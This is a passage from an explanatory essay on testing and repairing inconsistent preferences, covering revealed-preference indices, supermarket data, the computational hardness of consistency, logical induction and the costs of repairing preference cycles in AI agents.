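Passing the test doesn't establish that an agent satisfies the four axioms. The theorem is about bundles of goods, so an agent could satisfy GARP when it buys goods and still violate Independence when it chooses between lotteries. Testing for expected utility requires a record of choices between lotteries, and those choices must fit a narrower family of utility functions.

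### Finding cycles in a graph

Many records contain only choices between two options at a time, with no prices. The agent can turn such a record into a graph, with a point for each option and an arrow from the option it chose to the one it rejected. If a path along the arrows returns to its starting point, the record contains a cycle. In *Testing Theories of Choice Behaviour* (2015), Smeulders traces the use of such graphs in revealed preference to a 1971 paper by Koo.

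Suppose that an agent has chosen A over B, B over C, C over A, D over B, and A over D, and that it would have paid a little each time to get the option it chose, so we can rule out indifference.

To check for a cycle, the agent crosses out any option that has no arrow pointing to it, along with the arrows leading away from it, and repeats this for as long as it can. If everything disappears, the record has no cycle. In this case, the agent rejected every option at least once, so it can't cross anything out. Following the arrows from A reveals two cycles:

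```
A -> B -> C -> A
A -> D -> B -> C -> A
```

The agent can then see what would happen if it disregarded one of its choices:

| Choice dropped | Cycle that remains | Order of the options, best first |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | A, D, B, C | None |
| B over C | None | C, A, D, B |
| C over A | None | A, D, B, C |
| D over B | A, B, C | None |
| A over D | A, B, C | None |

Both cycles use "B over C" and "C over A", so dropping either choice removes both cycles. Dropping "A over B" leaves the longer cycle in place. If the agent had made only the first three choices, dropping any one of them would have worked, so the two choices involving D reduce the possible repairs from three to two, but they don't determine which one to make. Both remaining repairs rank A above D and D above B, but dropping "B over C" puts C first, while dropping "C over A" puts it last.

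The agent has never chosen between C and D, and that choice would break the tie. If it took C, dropping "C over A" would no longer be enough, because C, D and B would form a new cycle. If it took D, dropping "B over C" would leave a cycle of D, C and A. Either way, there would be only one choice the agent could drop to remove every cycle. Dropping it would be the smallest repair, but the agent would need some further reason to think it was the right one.

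### Measuring how serious a violation is

The simplest measure of severity, from Houtman and Maks, is the smallest number of observations that must be removed to make the rest consistent. For the five-choice record, that number is one. In a weighted version, an agent could give more weight to choices it had thought about carefully, so that it would be more reluctant to drop them.

Afriat's efficiency index uses prices. A revealed preference counts only if the rejected bundle was cheaper by some margin, and the index is 1 minus the smallest margin that removes all the violations. In the example of the apples and loaves, each rejected bundle cost 80% of the one the shopper bought, so a margin of 20% is enough and the index is 0.8. A record that satisfies GARP scores 1.

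*The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* (Echenique, Lee and Shum, 2011) proposed the money pump index, which is the amount a trader could extract from a cycle, divided by what the shopper spent on the purchases in it. For the apples and loaves, the index is $2 out of $10, or 20%.

The indices can disagree sharply. In another example from the 2011 paper, with one number filled in here, a consumer spends 10 cents, 10 cents and $1 on three bundles that form a cycle. The next bundle in the cycle would have cost the same the first two times, but only 1 cent the third time. Afriat's index breaks the cycle at its weakest link. The slightest margin is enough to do that here, so the index gives a perfect score. The money pump index counts the full 99-cent difference as a share of the $1.20 spent.

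In *On the Meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, Echenique (2021) gives an example of a shopper who buys one bundle for $1 when a second bundle would have cost $0.50. At different prices, the shopper buys the second bundle for $1, although the first would have cost $0.80.

| Record | Afriat's index | Money pump index | Purchases to drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apples and loaves | 0.8 | 20% | 1 of 2 |
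| The $0.50 and $0.80 bundles | 0.8 | 35% | 1 of 2 |
| The three-purchase cycle | 1 | 82.5% | 1 of 3 |

Economists often take a score of 0.8 on Afriat's index to mean that someone wastes 20% of their income. Echenique rejects this because money is wasted only if the same goal could have been reached for less, and it isn't clear what the shopper's goal is when no utility function fits their choices. If the goal were just to have the same bundles, this shopper could have saved 35% by buying each bundle at the prices they faced when they bought the other.

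Polisson and Quah defend the index by interpreting it more carefully. They take a score of 0.8 to mean that under some utility function, the shopper never overpaid by materially more than 20% on any purchase, and that under every well-behaved utility function, the shopper overpaid by nearly that much at least once. This interpretation is coherent, but it makes the score a measure of the worst single purchase under the most favourable utility function, which may be a poor guide to total losses.

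A high score doesn't guarantee stable preferences either. Echenique imagines two shoppers, Alice and Bob, who each switch between the same two sets of tastes. Alice uses one set in nine periods out of ten, while Bob alternates. Both score 0.8. The Houtman-Maks count distinguishes them, because dropping one purchase makes Alice's record consistent, while Bob's requires dropping five.

An agent considering repair would probably want more than one of these measures. The money pump index estimates how much it could lose in one run of a pump, and the Houtman-Maks count estimates how much of its behaviour would have to change. None of these measures includes the chance that someone will run the pump. Echenique and colleagues call their devious trader "a fictional character" and take no position on whether such traders drive inconsistent consumers out of markets.

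### What supermarket records contained

Echenique and colleagues applied their index to the food purchases of 494 households at four grocery stores in a large Midwestern US city. They divided the records, which ran from June 1991 to June 1993, into 26 four-week periods. 396 households violated GARP, and all but one of these had a violation that involved just two periods. An agent that only compared its choices in pairs might therefore still find most of its inconsistencies.

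The violations were mostly small. Among households with violations, the index averaged about 6% of food spending, or $12.80 of the $213 spent in a typical month.

Some of the violations may also have been errors in the data. The researchers used shelf prices, but some shoppers had coupons. They tested whether price errors about as large as the variation in coupon discounts, which had a standard deviation of 1.1 cents per unit, could account for the violations. They could not reject this explanation for any violation. The test rejected it in about 5% of the cases only when they assumed errors one-fifth as large.

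They found this convincing, but the test is lenient by design. It compares each violation with an upper limit on what errors could produce, so it rejects consistency too rarely. Errors could explain the violations, but the households' preferences may still have been inconsistent.

The 2011 study looked only at cycles of up to four purchases, because 26 periods allow about 4 × 10²⁵ possible cycles. Smeulders, Cherchye and colleagues (2013), in a comment also called *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, proved that the average index over all cycles is hard to compute and proposed using each household's largest and smallest values instead. Smeulders reports that, for the same 396 households, the largest values averaged 9.4% and the smallest 3.4%. One household's largest value was 40%. The original 6% lies between the two averages, so the correction doesn't overturn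 the finding, but the worst cycle could cost a household noticeably more than the average suggests.

Lanier and colleagues add up everything a trader could extract from the whole record. Their total is never smaller than the amount from a single cycle, but it can be positive even when a record satisfies GARP. Polisson and Quah describe a shopper who buys one unit each of two foods in normal times, at $1 per unit, and two units of each during a festival, at $2 per unit. The shopper spends $10 in all, but could have bought the same two bundles for $8 by getting the larger one in normal times and the smaller one during the festival. Wanting to eat more at the festival isn't inconsistent, so an agent that treated every such saving as a sign of faulty preferences would change preferences that had nothing wrong with them.

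### What a record can't show

A cycle in a record may have causes other than inconsistent preferences. The agent may have chosen by mistake or written down the wrong price. It may also have been indifferent between the options, or unable to compare them, and picked one arbitrarily. A record that shows only which option the agent took doesn't distinguish these cases from a real preference, which is why the five-choice example needed the assumption that the agent would have paid for each choice.

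The agent's tastes may also have changed between choices, as Davidson and colleagues warned. Echenique points out that preferences that are unstable enough can explain any data. Echenique and colleagues looked for changing tastes in ice cream purchases, expecting larger violations between summer and winter than between two colder seasons. But the average index was 1.5% between summer and winter and 2.2% between winter and spring. Seasonal price cuts might have hidden a real change in tastes, however, since groceries are often cheaper when demand for them is highest.

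They also argued that unstable tastes would produce large money pump indices, so the small ones they found were evidence of stability. Echenique later weakened this argument with an example in which a shopper's two sets of tastes move further apart, yet the shopper's choices become more consistent as measured by Afriat's index. He noted that the money pump index has a similar problem.

Whether the agent finds an inconsistency depends just as much on how it labels its options. Suppose that when it chose C over A, that particular A was damaged. Relabelling it A* leaves the arrows A to B, A to D, D to B, B to C, and C to A*, which contain no cycle, so the agent has nothing to repair. But relabelling can remove any cycle, as in Bales's fruit example, so an agent that did it freely would never find a violation. Combining all package sizes of a brand into a single product, as the 2011 study did,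 is a labelling decision of this kind.

A record usually also leaves out many choices. Grocery data don't include rent or restaurant meals, so researchers have to assume that preferences over food can be separated from preferences over everything else. *Testing for separability is hard* (2014) finds that every empirical study of consumption makes an assumption like this, explicitly or not. A household's grocery purchases could violate GARP because of choices the data leave out.

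The opposite problem is that a record can be consistent even when the agent's preferences contain a cycle. If a shopper always spends the whole budget, and their income doubles while prices stay the same, the old and new purchases can't contradict each other, because the shopper couldn't have afforded the new bundle on the old income. Economists say such data have low power.

A sparse record can also miss inconsistencies. An agent with 100 options has 4,950 possible pairs. If it makes one choice a day, each between a different pair, it will cover about 7% of them in a year. If the pairs come up at random, the chance that the record includes all three choices in a given three-option cycle is about 1 in 2,500. A year of consistent choices would therefore be very weak evidence that the agent's preferences are coherent overall.

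Power is also hard to measure. One method, from Bronars, replaces the real shoppers with imaginary ones who spend at random and counts how many violate GARP. In the 2011 data, only three or four of 494 random shoppers violated it, compared with 396 of the real households. Echenique and colleagues conclude that random spending is a poor benchmark because it can look very close to rational. Shoppers can be inconsistent in many other ways, and researchers have no agreed model of them.

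### Inspecting the agent instead

An agent that could read its own code might avoid some of these problems. For example, the tenant who prefers whichever flat is better on at least two of three criteria won't have a cycle in his record until he has compared three flats that form one. Someone who could read his rule could work out that it allows cycles, and why, before he had seen any flats.

Inspection is harder for a system whose preferences aren't written down as a rule. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, do something in between. A language model chooses its next word or part of a word by giving every candidate a numerical score, then converting the scores to probabilities. When the model has to answer "A" or "B", the researchers read the two scores as the utilities of the options. The probability of answering A is

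exp(score of A ÷ T) / [exp(score of A ÷ T) + exp(score of B ÷ T)]

if we ignore all other possible answers. T is a setting called temperature, which controls how random the choice is.

Reading a model's scores separates noise from preference, which a record of its choices can't do. Suppose a model scores A at 2, B at 1 and C at 0, and its temperature T is 1. The scores are consistent, but the model will choose A over B only 73% of the time. If it chooses once between each pair, the record will contain a cycle about 13% of the time. Someone with access to the scores would see that there was nothing to repair. When a model's scores are hidden, Buchanan and Foster have to estimate them from many repeated choices, as they would with people.

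Inspection also helps with sparse data, because an agent can ask itself about choices it has never faced. In the five-choice example, it could compare C with D before anyone offers it that choice.

But each set of scores comes from a particular question, and Buchanan and Foster find that moving an option to another place on the menu can change its score, so the scores aren't a finished list of preferences. They also require the model to answer immediately, which they compare to quick, associative thinking in people. The scores may therefore be a poor guide to what a model would choose after reasoning at length. Here the researchers read the scores from outside, and the model that produces them may not be able to inspect them itself.

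### Bad luck, false beliefs or faulty preferences

When an agent discovers it has lost money, bad luck is the easiest explanation to check, provided the agent has recorded its options as well as its balance. It can work out whether it would have lost however events had turned out. Someone who lost a bet on a horse could have won if the race had gone differently, but the agent in the A, B, C money pump ends up holding A again with less money regardless of luck.

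A sure loss can also come from beliefs. The bettor who bought tickets on both horses was certain to lose because of inconsistent beliefs about the horses' chances, so changing the bettor's preferences would have been the wrong repair.

False beliefs are harder to identify because they can leave the same record of choices as inconsistent preferences. Lanier and colleagues show that a shopper with consistent preferences who misperceives prices can make purchases that are open to a money pump. Suppose the prices of apples and loaves swap every week, and the shopper always goes by last week's list. They buy more loaves in week 1 because they think loaves are cheaper, and more apples in week 2 because they think apples are cheaper. They lose $2 even though their preferences are consistent.

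With enough data, the method can recover this shopper's true utility function, assuming that the prices the shopper perceives follow the same overall distribution as the real ones and that the shopper chooses perfectly given what they perceive. The purchases and true prices don't establish either assumption.

Unlike the economist, the agent can correct the belief and face the choice again. If the shopper gets an up-to-date price list and starts buying whichever food is cheaper, the old list caused the inconsistency. If they keep buying more of the expensive food, their preferences are the more likely cause, although their tastes might have changed in the meantime. To know which belief to correct, the agent also needs a record of what it thought the prices, odds and options were when it chose.

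## How hard it is to compute fully consistent preferences

An agent can easily check its past choices for a cycle. Omohundro's conclusion requires much more, because an expected-utility maximiser must be consistent over every option it could face, and there may be too many to list. Checking a set of general rules for cycles, or picking the best option every time, can be so hard that no known method is fast enough.

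### How computer scientists measure difficulty

Computer scientists usually compare problems by how quickly the number of steps needed to solve them grows as the input gets longer. A method that takes n² steps for n items (polynomial growth) needs 2,500 steps for 50 items. A method that takes 2ⁿ steps (exponential growth) needs about 1.1 quadrillion, because each extra item doubles the work. A problem counts as tractable if some method solves every case of it in polynomial time, which is a generous standard, since even n¹⁰⁰ steps would qualify.

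A standard example of a hard problem is 3-SAT, which is to decide whether some setting of a list of yes-or-no variables meets every condition in a given list. Each condition offers three alternatives, such as "v₁ is true, or v₂ is false, or v₃ is true". Checking a proposed setting is quick, but no known method always finds a valid one quickly when one exists.

NP is the class of problems for which we can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give us a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem has a fast method, but nobody has proved this conjecture, known as P ≠ NP. Results about intractability usually assume it or something stronger.

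PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The hardest of these, called PSPACE-complete, are at least as hard as anything in NP and probably harder, because there may be no short solution to check.

### Finding a cycle and choosing what to drop

The crossing-out method for finding cycles in a choice record is fast because it removes each option and arrow at most once. The work grows roughly in proportion to the record's size, and a laptop could check a million choices.

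Finding the smallest set of choices to drop, which gives the Houtman-Maks count, is much harder. Computer scientists call this the minimum feedback arc set problem, and Richard Karp showed in 1972 that it is NP-hard. If 40 choices might have to be dropped, there are over a trillion possible combinations. Algorithms can often skip most of them, but the running time of every known algorithm grows exponentially in the worst case.

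An agent that doesn't insist on the smallest repair has an easier job. It can find a cycle, drop one of the choices in it, and repeat until no cycles remain. It can also list the options in any order and drop every choice that disagrees with the list. If more than half of the choices disagree, it can reverse the list, and then fewer than half will. So the agent can remove every cycle by dropping at most half of its choices. But this could throw away many preferences that had nothing wrong with them, which matters to an agent that wants to protect its present goals.

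### Checking rules that cover many features

A record covers only past choices. To have preferences over every option it could face, an agent needs a compact way to store them. Suppose it describes each flat by a list of yes-or-no features, such as whether the flat has a balcony.

| Features | Possible flats | Pairs to compare |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 523,776 |
| 20 | about 1.05 million | 5.5 × 10¹¹ |
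| 30 | about 1.07 billion | 5.8 × 10¹⁷ |
| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | 6.0 × 10²³ |

A computer comparing a billion pairs a second would need about 18 years for 30 features and about a million times as long for 40.

A CP-net stores preferences as short conditional rules instead. One rule might be that, if the wine is red, the diner prefers meat to fish, other things being equal. Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues (2014), in *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets*, studied how hard it is to tell whether such rules lead to a cycle. Their smallest inconsistent example has two variables, which we can call wine and food:

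- With red wine, the diner prefers meat. With white wine, the diner prefers fish.
- With meat, the diner prefers white wine. With fish, the diner prefers red wine.

None of these rules looks strange, but together they produce a cycle, in which each arrow leads to a meal the diner prefers:

```
red + meat -> white + meat -> white + fish -> red + fish -> red + meat
```

Goldsmith and colleagues proved that checking a CP-net for cycles is PSPACE-complete, as is working out whether its rules rank one given outcome above another. The proofs treat each rule as an action that changes one feature, so looking for a cycle becomes the planning problem of whether some series of actions can lead back to the starting point. The series may be extremely long. One step of the proof adds a counter made of n yes-or-no variables, which can run through 2ⁿ values before it stops. A computer can follow such a series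 while storing only the starting point and the current position, so memory isn't the obstacle.

An agent could avoid the problem by ordering the features and letting its preferences about each one depend only on earlier ones. A CP-net built this way is always consistent. But this restriction rules out some sensible preferences. Suppose a diner wants red wine with meat, meat with red wine, white wine with fish and fish with white wine. These preferences contain no cycle, but they violate the restriction because the preferred wine depends on the food and the preferred food depends on the wine.

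### Choosing as if maximising expected utility

An agent can guarantee consistent preferences by storing a formula that scores every outcome, because comparing scores can't produce a cycle. It then has to find the option with the best score. A delivery firm that wants the shortest round trip through 30 towns can easily compare any two routes, but there are about 4.4 × 10³⁰ possible routes. This is the travelling salesman problem, which is NP-hard.

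The representation theorem shows only that a consistent agent chooses *as if* it were maximising expected utility, which leaves open whether its choices come from calculation, habit or instinct. But in *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of "as if"-explanations*, van Rooij, Wright and colleagues (2018) examined the five most sensible readings of "as if" in the literature and concluded that none of them gets around intractability.

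Suppose someone's choices always maximised a utility function that is intractable to maximise. The economist Modibo Camara argues that we could then translate a hard problem into a menu, let the person choose, and read the solution off the choice. However the person made the choice, they would be quickly solving problems that no known computer program can solve quickly.

Saying that agents reach the right choices through heuristics doesn't help either. In *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations*, van Rooij, Wright and Wareham (2012) call such explanations dysfunctional and recommend revising the theory of what the mind computes. That seems right, because a shortcut that sometimes gives a different answer computes a different function. An agent with good shortcuts may do well without choosing as an expected-utility maximiser would. People don't seem to choose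 that way on hard problems either. In *Decision-Making when Computational Complexity Drives Uncertainty*, Bossaerts reviews two decades of research and concludes that people don't handle the uncertainty caused by computational complexity as rational decision theory prescribes.

Giving up the axioms doesn't always make decisions easier, though. When a decision tree is small enough to write out in full, an expected-utility maximiser can work backward from the ends and keep only the best option at each branch. This shortcut fails for skew-symmetric bilinear utility, a more general model that can represent preference cycles. *Complexity of Solving Decision Trees with Skew-Symmetric Bilinear Utility* (Gilbert and Spanjaard, 2017) shows that finding the best plan under this model is NP-hard, but takes only polynomial time if the agent is allowed to randomise.

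### Tractable choices and narrow bracketing

Camara (2021), in *Computationally Tractable Choice*, asks which agents can satisfy the axioms and still choose in a reasonable time. In the model, an agent makes many decisions together. For example, an investor might choose one of two funds in each of 30 markets. There are only 60 funds but about 1.07 billion possible combinations, and the returns on different funds may be correlated.

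Camara calls a way of choosing rational if it maximises the expected value of some continuous utility function, and tractable if a computer program could make every choice in polynomial time. Suppose an agent's choices are rational and tractable, and the agent doesn't care which decision a payoff comes from. If P ≠ NP, its utility function must add up a separate score for each decision. The agent then behaves like a narrow bracketer, which makes each decision without considering the others.

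This is a severe restriction. An investor who cares only about total income can't meet the conditions without being indifferent to risk. Most investors would rather have a guaranteed $1 million than a 50% chance of $2 million, and a utility function that reflects this can't be split into a separate score for each fund.

If the agent does care which decision a payoff comes from, Camara finds that a slightly wider range of preferences is feasible to compute, under a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. Someone choosing sunscreen, a winter coat and a place to live can work out what to buy in each place and then decide where to live. The agent can account for connections between decisions this way only if there aren't too many of them.

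Narrow bracketing can be costly. *A Theory of Choice Bracketing under Risk* discusses a classic experiment that offers people two choices at once:

- Choice 1: (A) a sure gain of $2.40, or (B) a 25% chance of gaining $10.
- Choice 2: (C) a sure loss of $7.50, or (D) a 75% chance of losing $10.

*A Theory of Choice Bracketing under Risk* (2021) notes that people commonly pick A and D. Adding up the payoffs shows why this is a mistake.

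| Choices | 25% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|
| A and D | Gain $2.40 | Lose $7.60 |
| B and C | Gain $2.50 | Lose $7.50 |

Choosing B and C gives the same odds as choosing A and D, with 10 cents more in every outcome. But an agent could pick A and D and still satisfy all four axioms. Suppose it scores a gain as the square root of its size and a loss as minus the square root of its size, then adds the scores from the two choices. A scores 1.55 and B averages 0.79, while D averages −2.37 and C scores −2.74, so A and D maximise its expected utility. The axioms allow this because the agent can treat a dollar from the first choice and a dollar from the second as different goods. If the agent actually wants money, these preferences serve it badly even though they are consistent.

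*Revealing Choice Bracketing* (2020) proves that, for bundles of goods, well-behaved preferences are consistent with both narrow bracketing and choosing by the total only if each good has a fixed value per unit. So an agent that values a second loaf less than the first can't do both.

### Why breaking the axioms can pay

The agent could instead keep its real objective and settle for achieving it approximately. Suppose it wants to maximise the expected square root of its total payoff. Under another standard assumption about computation, Camara proves that no tractable choice rule that satisfies the axioms can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best possible result as the number of decisions grows. But a simple rule that breaks the axioms guarantees at least half.

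In a numerical version of the proof's example, the agent makes 98 decisions, and its payoffs depend on a number drawn at random from 1 to 100, each equally likely. In each decision it can take a *clustered* lottery, which pays 1 if the number is 99 or 100, or a *scattered* lottery, which pays 1 if the number matches that decision's position in the list.

A narrow bracketer compares a 2% chance of 1 with a 1% chance of 1 and takes the clustered lottery every time. It therefore has a 2% chance of getting 98 and otherwise gets nothing. The expected square root of its payoff is 0.02 × √98, or about 0.20.

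The greedy rule goes through the decisions in order, taking into account the lotteries already chosen and treating later ones as if they will pay nothing. It takes the clustered lottery first, as the narrow bracketer does. Another clustered lottery would then add 0.02 × (√2 − 1), or about 0.008, while a scattered one adds 0.01. So it takes the scattered lottery in the other 97 decisions, for a total of 0.02 + 0.97 = 0.99, which no other combination exceeds.

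| Decisions | Narrow bracketing | Greedy rule |
|---|---|---|
| 98 | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| 9,998 | 0.02 | Almost 1 |

The greedy rule won't always find the best combination. It is guaranteed to achieve at least half the best combination's value only if extra payoff never makes the agent worse off and each addition is worth no more when the agent already has more.

The rule breaks the axioms because it gives earlier decisions absolute priority over later ones, which violates Continuity. Gustafsson's arguments don't show that such an agent faces a sure loss, so it has little reason to change. Camara also describes an agent that works out what a consistent rule and the greedy rule would each choose, then takes the better option by its real objective. This agent never does worse than the consistent rule, but it can choose X over Y from one menu and Y over X from another.

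Unlike cyclic preferences, this case creates a problem for Omohundro's inference. The agent has a consistent objective but makes inconsistent choices, so if it found a contradiction in its choice record, it would have no faulty preference to repair. It could also lose most of its payoff by forcing its choices to fit a utility function.

It is less clear how often this would happen. The theorem describes what happens as the number of decisions grows without limit, and Camara points out that a program could memorise the best answers for any fixed collection of menus. The result also concerns the worst case. Suppose a program solves 99% of problems within a minute and would need a year for the rest. A sensible agent could stop after a minute and guess. In *Tractable Choice*, Camara accepts that this may be perfectly reasonable, but says the agent isn't rational by the standard definition, which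 requires the best choice every time. That is a fair reply, but an agent that fell short on only 1% of problems might be very hard to exploit in practice.

### Keeping probabilities consistent

Expected utility also requires consistent probabilities. The bettor who gave each of two horses a 60% chance of winning could have fixed the mistake with simple arithmetic, but mistakes that involve logic can be much harder to find.

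If one statement implies another, the laws of probability require an agent to be at least as sure of the second as of the first. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) applies this to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from anything, including 1 + 1 = 2. An agent that obeys the laws of probability must then be as sure of the claim as of 1 + 1 = 2, even if it has never calculated the digit. Full consistency therefore requires the agent to know every logical consequence of what it accepts.

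Checking probabilities for consistency is NP-hard, even for a finite list of beliefs. Suppose an agent is certain of each condition in a 3-SAT problem. Its beliefs are consistent exactly when some setting of the variables meets all the conditions, so a fast test for consistency would also be a fast way to solve 3-SAT.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) concludes that we can't expect estimates made with limited computing power to obey the laws of probability, because obeying them takes computation. An agent could have perfectly consistent preferences over outcomes and still make losing bets because it hasn't finished thinking.

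### Coarser descriptions and approximation

An agent can reduce the work by ignoring some distinctions. If it describes flats by 10 yes-or-no features instead of 30, there are only 1,024 types of flat and about half a million pairs, which it can easily compare and rank consistently. But it then treats flats as equal when they differ only in the other 20 features, so it may turn down a free swap that it would have wanted if it had looked more closely. This is a missed gain rather than a sure loss, and may be worth accepting to make the ranking feasible.

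Approximation can also help, as the greedy rule shows, but sometimes a good approximation is as hard to find as the exact answer. If each 3-SAT condition involves three different variables, setting the variables at random fails it one time in eight, so guessing meets seven-eighths of the conditions on average. Johan Håstad proved that guaranteeing any larger fraction of the conditions is NP-hard, even when some setting meets them all. Most ways of approximating Bayesian inference, the standard method for updating probabilities, are also intractable unless we restrict the problems.

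Omohundro described in 2012 a sequence of approximately rational designs that get closer to full rationality as their resources grow, which fits his earlier proviso about resources.

But the best design for limited resources may not resemble an unfinished expected-utility maximiser. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian define a good agent as one running the best program for its machine and surroundings. They suspect, but say they haven't proved, that simple designs that would choose perfectly given enough time are a poor starting point for finding that program. Camara's greedy rule is one example of a good design for limited resources that doesn't satisfy the axioms.

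### Exploiters also have limited computing power

If an inconsistency is too hard for an agent to find, an exploiter may not find it either. A trader looking for a cycle in a CP-net faces the same PSPACE-complete problem as the agent. But the agent has to rule out every cycle, while the trader needs to find only one, and a short cycle like the diner's is easy to spot. The trader might also have helped to write the rules.

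Garrabrant and colleagues use this idea to define good reasoning for an agent that hasn't worked out all the consequences of its beliefs. They treat the agent's probabilities as prices in a market. If the agent gives a mathematical statement a 50% chance, traders can buy or sell a share for 50 cents, and the share is worth $1 if the statement is true. The agent is a *logical inductor* if no trader whose strategy takes polynomial time to compute can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

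The paper also gives an algorithm that meets this standard. For any trading strategy, there are prices at which a trader using it has no reason to buy or sell. The algorithm combines many strategies into one large trader, sets such prices for that trader, and adds more strategies each day.

A logical inductor's probabilities approach full consistency as its thinking time goes to infinity. It also learns useful patterns along the way. For example, if the distant digits of π are too hard to predict, it learns to give each one about a 10% chance of being a 7.

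The guarantee still allows large losses, as long as they are finite. A trader could take $1 million from the agent and then never profit again. The guarantee also doesn't cover traders who need more than polynomial time to work out their strategies. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm uses resources inefficiently, doesn't make decisions, and has poor bounds on how quickly it improves. They call it theoretically interesting "but ultimately impractical". *ARCHES* adds that the theory gives no useful estimate of how much computation a reasoner would need for a particular task.

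Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, extend the approach to decisions. In one of their examples, an agent chooses between a sure 0.6 and the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π, which pays 0 or 1. Standard decision theory requires the agent to calculate the digit, which is probably impossible in practice. Their agent instead learns which advice to trust by facing a long series of such choices.

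The advice comes from a collection of hypotheses. Each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward between 0 and 1. In the algorithm that Oesterheld and colleagues describe, the hypotheses take part in an auction, with these steps in every round:

1. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the wealth it has.
2. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the actual reward.
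3. Every hypothesis gets a small allowance, so that one that has run out of wealth can eventually bid again.

A hypothesis that promises too much loses its wealth and influence. Over time, the agent's own estimates stop being too high on average, and the agent ignores an attractive promise only if the hypothesis making it has a bad enough record.

This protects the agent from a trader. Suppose the agent can quickly work out that refusing to trade will get it 0.6 in every round. The hypothesis "refuse, and expect 0.6" is then always right, so the agent can estimate its reward at less than 0.6 only a finite number of times. Since it doesn't overestimate on average, its average reward can't stay below 0.6 in the long run. This holds however clever the trader is, as long as the agent can recognise the safe option quickly.

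The protection applies only to the long-run average. The agent could lose in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. By round 1,048,576 it would have lost 21 times, which hardly affects the average, but its total losses would keep growing. The theorem also sets no limit on how long the agent takes to learn. And if the hypotheses include everything a computer could work out within some time limit, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, except in trivial cases, the agent needs more time than that limit, although the extra time can grow very slowly.

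Their agent also considers only the reward in the current round. A trader could offer it a good deal today that leaves it with worse options tomorrow, and the theorem's benchmark for its rewards would include only the safe options it actually faced. The theorem doesn't guarantee the foresight that stops the simple money pump. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a stronger version of their standard would also produce the kind of consistency that logical inductors reach.

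Both theories measure everything in dollars or numerical rewards. A single numerical scale can't represent the A, B, C cycle, so neither theory describes how an agent with cyclic preferences would come to have consistent ones.

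## When repair costs less than tolerating losses

An agent that can't make all its preferences consistent might still be able to repair a cycle it has found. Whether the repair is worth making depends on what the cycle costs and what a blocking rule would cost instead, and working this out takes effort. The economist John Conlisk argues in *Why Bounded Rationality?* (1996) that thinking is a cost like any other, and that a rule of thumb often gives an adequate answer where a more elaborate method would take too much effort. For example, some people buy cheap appliances whose energy bills outweigh the saving on the price. They rarely buy appliances, so learning to choose well may take a lot of effort compared with what it would save.

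### Comparing the three responses

Suppose an agent receives n offers per period. Each has a chance q of leading to exploitation, which costs the agent l. It values a loss in the next period at d times the same loss now. If it does nothing, its total expected loss is

n × q × l / (1 − d)

Dividing by 1 − d adds up the discounted losses from every period. The factor d can also include the chance that the agent will still exist in the next period.

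In an example with invented numbers, an agent receives 2 offers per period, each with a 5% chance of costing it 1, and its discount factor d is 0.99. It expects to lose 0.1 per period, or 10 in total. A blocking rule costs 1 to set up and stops four-fifths of the losses. Repair stops all of them, but finding the faulty preference and checking the change costs 6. The agent also loses 2 by its present standards, because after the repair it will make some choices it now disagrees with.

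| Response | Initial cost | Later cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toleration | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Blocking rule | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Repair | 6 | 2 | 8 |

The blocking rule costs this agent less than either repair or toleration. If we compared only repair and toleration, we would predict that the agent rewrites its preferences. If L is the total loss from toleration, the rule costs 1 + 0.2 × L, so repair costs less than the rule only when L is above 35. For L to be that high, exploitation would have to be more than 3.5 times as frequent as in the example.

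| Total loss from toleration | Cheapest response |
|---|---|
| Below 1.25 | Toleration |
| Between 1.25 and 35 | Blocking rule |
| Above 35 | Repair |

Repair is even harder to justify for an agent that already has the rule. The agent has already paid the set-up cost, so repair would save it only the losses that the rule fails to stop. These exceed the repair cost of 8 only when L is above 40, which would require exploitation to be four times as frequent.

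The agent could also repair only some of its preferences. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, suggest building AI systems that have complete preferences within each context but none between contexts, partly because they think such systems would be safer. A limited repair could also save money. Suppose the agent makes ten kinds of decision, which contribute equally to the cost of repair, but 90% of its losses come from two of them. Repairing only those two costs 1.2 for search and checking and 0.4 in changed values, and leaves losses of 1, for a total of 2.6. This is slightly less than the cost of the blocking rule. So partial repair can be the best response even at the original rate of exploitation, but it leaves the agent's preferences about the other eight kinds of decision unchanged.

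### More offers, longer horizons and more copies

The threshold of 3.5 holds only if the 2 lost through changed values stays the same as exploitation becomes more frequent. This is a reasonable assumption if the agent receives the same number of offers and more of them come from exploiters. But if it receives more offers of every kind, it will probably also face more ordinary choices in which its new preferences lead it to choose something it now likes less.

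The same problem arises when the agent cares more about the distant future or when many copies share its preferences. Developers can find a repair once and install it in every copy, but each copy may then make choices the original would have disagreed with. If the agent tolerates its losses instead of repairing its preferences, each of the four changes in the table raises its loss to 40.

| Change to the example | Toleration | Blocking rule | Repair, if changed values cost 2 in total | Repair, if that cost grows with the number of choices |
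|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each offer is four times as likely to lead to exploitation | 40 | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| Four times as many offers | 40 | 9 | 8 | 14 |
| d rises from 0.99 to 0.9975 | 40 | 9 | 8 | 14 |
| Four copies instead of one | 40 | 9 | 8 | 14 |

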